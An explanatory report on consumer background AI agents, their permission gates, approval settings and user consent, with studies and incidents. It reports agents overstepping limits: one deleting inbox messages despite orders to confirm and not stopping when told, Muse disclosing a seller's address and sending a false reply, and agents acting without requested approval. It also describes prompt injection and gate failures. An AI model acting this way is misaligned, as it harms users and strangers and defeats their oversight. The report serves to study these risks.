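# Background AI agents that act without per-action review, and whether their users have consented

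## What background agents are and where a person's review can fall

A background agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's accounts while the person is not watching. It might sort a mailbox overnight, look for a cheaper hotel, or fill in a form on a website where the user has an account. By the end of 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered one to consumers, and hobbyists could run a free one at home.

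Background agents usually ask before they send a message or spend money, but they don't ask before every action, and users can often set them to ask less. An agent can then email a client or charge a card when nobody has read the draft or seen the price. How this happens is mostly an engineering question. Whether the user agreed to it is harder to settle, because the only recorded approval may be one they gave weeks earlier, on a setup screen, to a whole class of actions.

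### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot only answers in text, so someone who asks one about changing a flight gets an explanation of the airline's rules and must then open the airline's site. An agent can open the site itself. Mithun MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes a homemade setup belonging to Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru. One part reads Kurian's Gmail and summarises the previous day's important messages, and another switches on a PC remotely and vacuums chosen rooms. The mail module only reports, so if it makes a mistake, Kurian misses a message. It starts to matter whether a person reviews an action beforehand when the action changes something outside the conversation, as vacuuming does.

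*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more exactly, as a software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. An agent acts through "tools", pieces of software that let it click a button or fetch a web page. The paper also distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people tend to confuse. Agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and it grows with the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which developers designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy, whereas one that has full access to someone's mailbox but checks every reply with its owner has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

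A background agent keeps working after the user has closed the app or walked away, so some computer has to stay on. When Anthropic first let people text instructions from a phone to its Claude agent on their Mac, in March 2026, the Mac had to stay awake with the Claude app running, VentureBeat reported. By July, Anthropic was running sessions of Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, on remote machines, and its *Release notes* (2026) describe scheduled tasks that run "with no device online". Meta built its agent Muse this way from the start. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, an emulated personal computer in the cloud. Katie Paul of Reuters explained in September 2026 that this machine keeps Muse working when the person is not using it.

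Something must also start the agent. Often it runs on a schedule. The user picks "every morning" or "every Friday" once, and the agent runs at that time from then on. It can also start on a trigger, which is an event such as an incoming message. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams share, can respond to requests that arrive in the messaging app Slack, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives a household example. A dot, the company's always-on agent, detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

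The television example also shows that an agent can run in the background without taking unreviewed actions. The dot finds the discount with nobody watching, but it still waits for approval. Per-action review means showing the person one specific action (a draft, a price, a form) and waiting for approval before doing it. A notice that an email has gone out doesn't qualify, because the agent didn't wait for approval. A box asking "Allow this agent to send email?" doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't show the person an email. If the answer also covers later emails, the user has given a standing permission, which is a single approval for many future actions.

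Review takes time and effort, which is why people give standing permissions. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes letting three of these agents manage one inbox for several weeks and coming to trust them to pick out what mattered. Siegler still rejected every reply they drafted, wanting to know what they were telling people in Siegler's name, and found reviewing the drafts tedious. This is one enthusiast's experience, but many users probably also want to check what agents write for them and find the checking tedious.

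### Three routes into an account

A connector links an agent to an outside service, such as a mailbox, and the user sets it up through that service's own sign-in page. Each connector has an access scope, the list of things it may do in the account, such as read, draft or send. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read until July 2026, when Anthropic added write tools that let Claude draft, send and organise email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings and create files. Before staff can use these tools, an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, has to consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator has to switch the tools on for the organisation. So the person who accepts the scope may not be the person in whose name the mail is sent. A scope that simply allows an agent to read or send mail also doesn't limit which mail it sends or to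 whom, or require anyone to read the mail first. Meta offers finer control for Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes permissions that a user can limit to one task, service, transaction or period.

A device permission lets the agent operate the user's computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer, typing and opening files. Anthropic gave Claude this ability in March 2026. OpenAI did something similar with the desktop version of Codex, its coding agent. Andrew Ambrosino of the Codex team told VentureBeat that Codex can click on, launch and type into any app on the machine. This is convenient because the agent doesn't need a connector for each service, but the user loses the list of scopes that comes with each connector. If a mail program is open on the desktop, an agent with this permission may be able to use it, even if the user never connected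 a mailbox.

The third route is the logged-in session, in which a website treats whoever controls the browser as the account holder. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent that navigated websites on its own computer and prompted the user to log in where a site required it. Newer products store the login. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that credentials, including passwords a person types into Muse's browser, go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in. The agent can generally click anything the account holder could, unless its maker has programmed it to stop.

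### The products in December 2026

Names and availability have changed quickly. Google launched its agent as Gemini Spark in May 2026, for paying subscribers. *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google moved it in October to a button labelled "Task" on the home screen of its Gemini app. In November Google renamed it Tasks and made it free. The free version is available in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India, according to *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (商傳媒, 2026), a news report from Taiwan.

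OpenAI has two overlapping products, ChatGPT Work and Dots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* page describes a tool for producing finished documents and keeping recurring work moving, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* adds that it can stay with one project for hours. Dots are meant to persist between projects. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, explains that each Dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins link it to any of over 4,000 apps.

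OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Meta modelled Muse, is not backed by a company in the way Muse is. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project moved to a foundation.

| Product | Who can use it | What it can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | People in the US; free, or $20 or $100 a month | Send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and buy, using its own cloud browser | Meta, Axios |
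| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | All ChatGPT plans on desktop; Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans on web and mobile | Gather material from apps and files, produce reports and presentations, run recurring work | OpenAI, The Next Web |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide; on by default for Enterprise | Watch ongoing work across connected apps, suggest next steps or complete them | OpenAI, Keverenge |
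| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Pro and Max plans, as a research preview since 21 October | Work proactively from its own app; summarise an inbox and list what needs a reply | Anthropic, Siegler |
| Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark (Google) | Free in six countries | Manage a calendar, find recurring charges in mail, phone shops, sign in to accounts, pay with Google Pay | 商傳媒 |
| OpenClaw (open source) | Anyone able to run it on their own hardware or a rented server | Connect to messaging, calendar, email and files, and work largely unattended | MK |

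### Five levels of autonomy

An agent's abilities do not determine how much the user sees. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent that consults its user before each step or one that never does. They describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. They compare the levels using one hypothetical request, for an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States since 2022.

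At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page. The agent acts only when the user invokes it, and anything it proposes unprompted waits for approval. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its output directly.

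At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan only for transparency and contacts the user when it is stuck, needs a password or other credential, or needs approval for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions count as consequential. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read an activity log but can intervene only by using an emergency off-switch.

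Only level 1 ensures that the user approves everything the agent does. At levels 2 to 4, the agent still brings consequential actions to the user, and the levels differ in how much else it discusses. Other actions can go ahead without approval. A level 2 user may be able to watch them happen in a shared document, but watching is a weaker form of review than being asked. Level 5 has no per-action review. How much the user reviews at levels 2 to 4 therefore depends largely on which actions count as "consequential", and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to identify them reliably.

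Most of the consumer products sit near level 4, going by their makers' descriptions. Muse asks before more sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk ones that were previously authorised. Google requires explicit authorisation before a purchase. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set the goals and define what a dot may do on its own. These placements are approximate because an approval setting can move a product up or down the scale. In November 2025, for example, Claude's Chrome extension gained a "follow a plan" option, which lets the user approve a plan once and has the agent ask for no further permission until the job is done. Approving a plan is a kind of review, but the exact price of a purchase or wording of a message may not exist yet when the user approves it.

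### One instruction, nine actions

Suppose a user types "move my Thursday flight and tell the client" and goes into a meeting. An agent with a mail and calendar connector and a login for the airline would have to do roughly this:

| Action | Route | What a person could see first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the booking in the mailbox | Connector (read) | Page: the confirmation it found |
| 2. Check the calendar for free times and for which client is meant | Connector (read) | Page: the calendar entry it matched |
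| 3. Sign in to the airline's site | Logged-in session | Page: the sign-in screen |
| 4. Search for other flights and pick one | Logged-in session | Page: the options, with times |
| 5. Get the cost of the change | Logged-in session | Price: fare difference and any fee |
| 6. Confirm the change and pay | Logged-in session, stored card | Page and price: new flight, total, conditions |
| 7. Move the calendar entry | Connector (write) | Draft: the new entry and its guest list |
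| 8. Write to the client | None; nothing has left yet | Draft: the text |
| 9. Send the message | Connector (send) | Draft: final text and recipient |

An agent at level 1 would leave the planning to the user and carry out a step only on request or approval. At level 4, it would probably stop twice, at action 6, which spends money, and at action 9, which contacts another person. At level 5, the user would find a new boarding pass after the meeting, and perhaps an answer from the client. Under a "follow a plan" arrangement, the user might have approved "rebook for Friday morning, then email the client" before the agent found a price at action 5.

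Two stops are much better than none, but the agent still makes choices that the user doesn't review. In Feng and colleagues' example, the level 4 agent picks a format for the report and asks only for confirmation, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Likewise, at action 6 the user would see one flight and a yes-or-no button, after the agent had already decided at action 4 whether to pay more for a direct flight. The seemingly routine action 7 may also alert the client to the change before the user has seen any draft, because many calendar programs email every guest when an entry moves.

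The instruction "tell the client" doesn't specify what the message should say, so the agent could disclose something private. By action 8 it has searched the user's mail and calendar, and if the flight is moving because of a hospital appointment, it might mention the appointment in an attempt to be helpful. A user who sees the draft can delete that sentence. But if the user once gave the agent standing permission to email existing contacts, the message would go out without review, and the user might learn of the disclosure only from the client's reply.

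## How a system decides whether to ask before it acts

A user can tell an agent to check before it makes a payment or sends a message. The agent will usually comply, but the instruction is only one piece of the text the model processes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and didn't stop when the researcher told it to.

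Developers therefore put a gate between the agent and the outside world. To send an email, the agent can only make a request, known as a tool call, that names the "send email" tool and gives the recipient and text. The gate holds the request, classifies the action, and then runs it, refuses it, or shows it to the user and waits for an answer. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to AI models. Yan built a gate for this protocol as a proxy, a program that receives each tool call before the service does and forwards only the calls that the user's rules permit.

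A system can use fixed rules or a second AI model to decide whether to ask before it acts. Fixed rules are predictable, but if the rule for sending email is "ask", the system asks before sending a thank-you note as well as a resignation letter. A second model can tell those two apart, but it may judge similar requests differently, and a cleverly worded message may mislead it. Some products use both, so their users may find it hard to predict when they will be asked.

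### Sentinel, the gate in Meta's Muse

Meta's gate, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Axios explains that when Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user.

Meta separated Muse from Sentinel because it designed the system on the assumption that Muse may be under attack, as Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. An agent that reads mail and web pages can encounter prompt injections, which are passages written to pass for the user's instructions. Muse and its tools run in a closed-off part of the machine, and the security services run outside it. Even full administrator rights inside that part don't carry over to the rest of the machine. An attacker who takes control of Muse can therefore make it propose something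 harmful, but can't use it to override Sentinel's answer.

This stops the agent from skipping the gate, but the gate can still make a bad decision. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes Sentinel as a gate on outgoing traffic, not a content filter. If that is right, Sentinel might let through an email that mentions a hospital appointment because the recipient is permitted. Meta also runs separate models that inspect what goes into and comes out of Muse's main model. Sheasha says they look for threats such as prompt injection, which an indiscreet email may not contain. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who finds a prompt injection that works against a single user.

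Muse asks the user before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Meta seems to be strictest about purchases. When Muse launched in the UK in November 2026, Meta said that the user must approve every purchase separately, even from a connected store with stored payment details, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The policy on email is less clear, because Meta promises a check before sending but also offers permissions that last for a period of time, which are only useful if some later actions go ahead without a new approval.

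Meta's Muse does ordinary browsing without asking and stops only at actions that are hard to undo, according to PPC Land's summary of its designers' account. The designers worried that asking constantly would lead to "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a notice that appears all the time. When Muse does stop, it shows the user a card with buttons to accept or reject the action. The designers insisted on buttons here, although the rest of the product works by conversation. That seems sensible, because software could easily mistake a reply like "sounds good" for permission to pay.

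### What users can choose

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four approval settings for connected apps. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything in an app. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it must ask before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make some changes without asking, while higher-risk actions may need confirmation or may fail. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for every action the app supports, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. This last option is not in the standard account-wide menu, but it may appear in the settings of an individual app or connected account.

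OpenAI adds that "Allow low-risk actions" applies when no account, workspace, app or connection policy overrides it, which appears to make it the default. If so, ChatGPT makes some changes in a person's connected accounts without asking, even if that person has never opened the settings page.

This would be a considerable change from earlier in the year. In late May and early June, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They set permissions in each product as a user would, then checked whether the agent kept to them. At that time, the ChatGPT chatbot required approval for every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance.

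| Product | Approval choices | If the user changes nothing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Always ask; allow read actions; allow low-risk actions; sometimes allow all actions | Apparently "allow low-risk actions" | OpenAI |
| Muse | Separate read and write access, which the user can limit by task, service, transaction or period | Asks before emails and purchases | Meta, Axios |
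| Claude chatbot, mid-2026 | Blocked; needs approval; always allow | Asks the user, though a model sometimes approves instead | Michael and Roesner |
| Codex, mid-2026 | Ask the user; let a model review | Asks the user | Michael and Roesner |

Claude's Chrome extension has a similar range of settings: the user can approve actions manually, choose an automatic mode or skip all approvals.

In a managed workspace, such as an employer's ChatGPT account, the employer's policy may determine when the system asks for approval. Employees can still decline an individual action when asked, but they may have no say in which actions require their approval.

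### Who decides what is "low-risk"

The user picks the setting, but the company decides which actions fall under it. OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it reaches into another service, reveals something sensitive or is hard to reverse. Its examples include sending an email or invitation, editing or deleting a file, changing security settings, buying something, and sharing health or financial details. These categories are sensible, but OpenAI does not say that such actions will always be reviewed. Someone who selects "Allow low-risk actions" agrees without a complete list of the actions it covers, and OpenAI can presumably change which ones it covers later.

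Some actions are hard to classify. If a calendar program emails guests when an entry moves, moving a meeting with a client also sends the client a message. A gate that checks only the type of tool would classify the move as an edit to the user's own calendar. It would also have to check the guest list to classify it as a message to a client.

Yan's experiments with the proxy suggest how hard the sorting is. An AI model read the name, description and input format of 100 tools it had not seen before, and labelled each by what it could do, such as spend, send or delete. Its main label agreed with human annotators' for 90% of the tools, but its full set of labels matched theirs for only 69%. Yan then simulated a user who had banned one category of action outright. The gate failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Sending the model's less confident answers to the user cut this to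 11%, but the gate then held up 7% of harmless tools instead of 4%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a gate might do better on an ordinary mix. But none of the descriptions were written to deceive, as an attacker's would be.

Yan's classifier also labels each tool rather than each call, so "send email" gets the same label whether the message says "see you at six" or has a medical record attached. Checking each call would fix this, but the gate would then have to read the user's messages and assess their contents.

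### How an action goes out unreviewed

Sometimes the user chooses whether the system asks. A person who selects "Allow all actions" for a mail app has said fairly clearly that the agent may send email without asking. Claude Code, a coding agent, goes further with a mode called bypassPermissions, or "YOLO". Michael and Roesner consider this mode riskier than its automatic mode because no model reviews the actions either.

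An action can also run without review because the gate classed it as low-risk. The system is then working as designed, but the user may still be surprised, as with the calendar edit that notifies a client. The user agreed to a setting and the company decided that the setting covered such edits, but nobody decided whether to notify that client.

An earlier approval can also cover more than the user intended. The options on ChatGPT's approval card can include "Allow once", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow", and the last two approve later actions as well as the current one. A user who only wants to approve one email can therefore grant a standing permission by choosing either of them. OpenAI limits this by not offering "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

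Michael and Roesner found a less visible version in the Claude chatbot. They had set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. In the browser's technical log, the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. That inference is reasonable for a request like "write me an email", and an unsent draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to arrange it. They also found that they could not withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened.

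Finally, the check may fail, or an action may bypass it. The ChatGPT chatbot asked before using Gmail through a connector, but when Michael and Roesner used agent mode, it opened the same account in its remote browser without asking. They could not set any permissions for that browser. Device permissions, which people often grant during setup, can also let an agent bypass a check. A model that reviews actions will sometimes be wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that any defence of this kind misses some cases.

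These routes matter for consent because they give users different grounds for complaint. Someone who chose "Allow all actions" can at most say that they didn't understand the choice, while someone whose agent opened Gmail through a browser with no permission settings was never offered a choice.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Some simple arithmetic helps to show which actions deserve a prompt. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, q the chance that the user catches this when asked, L the loss if the unwanted action goes ahead, and c the cost of interrupting. A prompt prevents the loss only if the action is unwanted and the user catches it, which happens with probability p × q. On average, then, a prompt saves p × q × L, and the agent should ask if

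**p × q × L > c**

Suppose an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and attention. An agent has written a routine reply, and there is a 2% chance that the user wouldn't want it sent. If asked, the user would catch four out of five bad replies, each of which would do $20 of damage. Asking therefore saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.32 on average, which is less than $0.50, so the agent should send the reply without asking. If the agent is instead about to buy a non-refundable fare for $400, with a 5% chance that it's the wrong one, asking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $400 = $16 on average. That is 32 times the value of the user's time and attention, so the agent should ask.

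The numbers are made up, but asking about the fare would still be worthwhile if only one fare in 500 were wrong. The answer for the reply depends more on the numbers. If the chance of a bad reply were 4% instead of 2%, asking would save $0.64, so the agent should ask. An agent that has worked for someone for a week can't reliably tell a 2% risk from a 4% one, and its maker probably can't either. So the rule identifies actions that clearly need a prompt but is poor at settling everyday email.

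The rule also ignores harm to the client whose details the email discloses, unless the designer adds it to L, which is the user's loss. It leaves out the effects of delay. If the user is in a meeting for two hours, the cheap fare may be gone by the time they answer. It also doesn't account for users sometimes refusing an action that they needed. Finally, it compares only asking with not asking, although an agent might be able to act and then offer an undo button, which is better than either for some actions.

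More fundamentally, the rule treats a prompt only as a way to avoid losses. By the arithmetic above, M.G. Siegler's habit of checking every reply the agents drafted could easily be a waste of time. But people may reasonably want to decide what goes out under their name even when the agent would probably get it right, and they haven't agreed to a message just because checking it wouldn't have been worth the time.

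### Approval fatigue

The weakest number in the rule is q, the chance that the user catches a bad action. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests, lowers q. The table shows what a prompt saves as q falls. The middle row is a message to a client, with a 3% chance of being unwanted and a loss of $100 if it is.

| Action | Careful user (q = 0.8) | Distracted user (q = 0.3) | User who barely looks (q = 0.1) |
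|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | $0.32 | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Message to a client | $2.40 | $0.90 | $0.30 |
| Non-refundable fare | $16 | $6 | $2 |

If an interruption costs $0.50, the agent should ask a careful user about the client message, but asking a user who barely looks is no longer worth it. Asking about the fare is still worth it in every column, but that result can mislead. Wrong fares cost an average of $20 per purchase if nobody checks, and prompts prevent $16 of that loss when the user is careful but $2 when the user barely looks, even though the approval card looks the same in both cases.

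Fatigue also means that a needless prompt makes later prompts less useful. Suppose that twenty trivial prompts lower q from 0.8 to 0.7 by the time the fare comes up. The fare prompt then saves $14 instead of $16, so each trivial prompt costs 10 cents on top of the interruption. This is the argument for Meta's policy of stopping only at actions that are hard to undo.

The best-known measurement comes from coding agents, where Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. It also reported that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. Partly in response, it built an automatic mode for Claude Code in which a model handles the safer approvals. These prompts typically ask whether an agent may run a command or change a file, and programmers may be quicker to approve those than other people would be to approve an email to their landlord.

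A 93% approval rate also doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If 5% of actions are unwanted, a careful user who catches four-fifths of them will still approve 96% of prompts. Measuring fatigue requires knowing which actions the user should have refused. Anthropic's observation that attention falls as prompts pile up is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. The rate also doesn't measure how many people turn the prompts off altogether.

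### An experiment with three kinds of gate

Yan's main study did include actions that users arguably should have refused. It took place in August 2026 with 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions: inbox and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and tidying in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other 7 were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages, post publicly that the user was travelling, and permanently delete an old timesheet.

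Participants used one of three gates. Under per-action approval, they allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Under automated review, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Under user-written rules, participants decided beforehand whether the agent could take four kinds of action always, never, or only after asking. The four kinds were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

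| Gate | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than under per-action approval. It was 14.5 points lower than under automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for making several comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took time, and the total time saved over per-action approval could easily be due to chance.

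Approval methods also have to allow useful work. Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions under per-action approval and 96.9% under automated review. Completion was also high under user-written rules, so the people who wrote rules did not give up protection in exchange for much more completed work.

The rules failed because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them (67%). Under per-action approval, they approved 40% of the same kinds of action. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. None of the day's required tasks needed access to private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked all overreach in that category without affecting those tasks, but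 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

Yan's data don't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions. The two groups may also have differed, since Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, but the result was much the same among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, which makes that explanation less likely.

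The automated reviewer sent all 7 overreach actions to the participants and allowed 8 of the 11 required ones without asking, which removed nearly half of the prompts. But participants approved 46% of the overreach it flagged. This suggests that a good classifier won't protect people who approve the actions it flags, though the test was small, with one scripted day and one fixed decision per action.

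These approvals may overstate how inattentive people were, because "overreach" means anything outside the assigned task, and a user can be glad of something they didn't ask for. Under per-action approval, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. A better test is whether people approved actions they had already ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how they wanted an agent to handle some of the same actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned an action that the participant had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. That puts q at about 0.57, well below the 0.8 in the examples above, even though the session lasted only about 11 minutes and the description was on the screen.

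The study doesn't show fatigue. The group that saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach, so 18 prompts in one sitting were evidently not enough to tire people, though fatigue might take weeks to set in. The participants also didn't have their own money or messages at stake, which could have made them either more careless or more willing to refuse than they would be at home.

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that let most of the overreach through. A company therefore can't use its users' sense of control as evidence that its approval settings work. The study also suggests that per-action review doesn't guarantee consent. The people who approved the lounge pass had seen the specific action and its price. Some of them may have wanted it, but others had probably stopped weighing each request.

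### Narrower rules

If people won't commit to "always" or "never", more specific rules might help. Yan suggests that when a user always approves messages to one colleague, the agent could offer a rule allowing those messages and keep asking about new recipients. Payment mandates, which record what an agent may buy and within what limits, apply a similar idea to shopping.

Besides testing the five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions. They checked whether each proposal required little effort from the user, gave its rules a precise formal meaning, and enforced them in a way that gives the same answer every time. Twelve reduced the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting them from the user's request. Eleven had formal rules and twelve had consistent enforcement,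 but none fully achieved all three. These qualities are hard to combine because rules in ordinary language are easy to write but vague, so an AI model usually has to interpret them, and the user is again relying on a model's judgment.

Commercial agents did worse on these measures. Michael and Roesner found that they tended either to prompt users constantly or to hand decisions to a reviewing model that users could barely see or control. Despite Cowork's folder permissions, commercial agents did better than the research systems at letting people change their minds. Only 6 of the 21 research proposals clearly allowed a user to change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learned new rules from the user's answers to prompts and gave the user no way to prevent or reverse this, so a single hurried approval could become a permanent rule.

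Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions. The agent announces an action and carries it out unless the user cancels in time. This would interrupt people less than a prompt that waits for an answer, and it would work well for archiving a newsletter. But the agent would treat silence as approval, and a user in a meeting would probably not see the countdown.

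## Agents that read and answer mail and messages

An agent can answer an email in seconds, but nobody can take back the reply once the recipient has read it. A standing permission to reply also covers an unusually wide range of actions, including thanking a colleague, accepting an offer and telling a stranger where the user lives.

### How an automatic reply goes out

An agent starts work when the mail service notifies it of a new message or when it checks the mailbox on a schedule. ChatGPT Work can watch Gmail or Slack this way. Eric Hal Schwartz, who tested the feature for TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, told it to interrupt him only when a message created an actual obligation, and to have a draft ready. Anyone who knows the address can trigger the agent by sending a message, including one with a prompt injection hidden in the text.

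The agent then decides whether the message needs an answer. If it wrongly ignores a message, the user may miss a deadline. If it answers one it should have ignored, it may confirm to a spammer that somebody reads the mailbox, or start a loop in which it and another person's agent keep answering each other. At one message a minute, the two agents would exchange 480 messages in an eight-hour night.

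AI agents that answer mail can end up answering each other, as holiday auto-replies once did. Mail engineers dealt with the earlier problem in RFC 3834, a technical standard from 2004, under which automatic responders should label their messages as automatic, not answer messages that carry such a label, and limit how often they write to the same sender. An AI agent that sends through its user's ordinary account may leave the label out. Its replies also vary and read like a person's, so the agent at the other end may not recognise them as automatic.

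Next, the agent gathers context by searching earlier mail, the calendar and perhaps some files. It has to guess if it finds too little, but too much context gives it private facts that it may put in the reply. In the example of the moved flight, the agent would find the hospital appointment at this step.

When an agent writes a reply, the main danger apart from disclosure is that it makes a promise the user didn't intend, since short, polite replies are often commitments. If a supplier asks someone to confirm 40 units at the new price, replying "Confirmed, thanks!" may place an order. (A later section covers whether an agent's promise legally binds its user.) The agent can also send the reply to the wrong people, by choosing the wrong one of two contacts with the same name or by answering everyone on a thread when only the sender should see the reply. An email can also specify a reply address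 that differs from the sender's, so a reply may go somewhere the user wouldn't expect.

Finally, the agent saves the reply as a draft or sends it. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using an agent called Instinct, through WhatsApp, to draft a reply to a company's PR representative. Instinct mistakenly sent the email while Bhatia was still working on the wording. Nothing bad came of it, and Bhatia doesn't explain why the email went out. The cause may have been that edits and approvals came through the same chat, so Instinct had to infer from ordinary sentences whether the text was final. Muse's designers insisted on accept and reject buttons to avoid this kind of confusion.

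### The Marketplace pickup

Muse's buttons help only when Muse stops to ask. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes the case of Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. In late September 2026, days after Muse's launch, Robb put it in charge of selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace to see whether it could spare him the bargaining. By his account, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed to a low price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup, and he learned of this only after the buyer had come to his building.

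Late that night, Muse told Robb what had happened, and he posted a screenshot of its message. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from that screenshot. The buyer reached the building around 9:15pm and messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 an automatic reply told the buyer "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized from Robb's account and offered to try again another day, before Robb knew about the first appointment. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

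David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer showed up. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that neither statement settled the matter, because Singleton had described other cases and Robb's screenshots couldn't show which permissions he had already given.

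Robb and Singleton may both have been right. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, published in October, reports that Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

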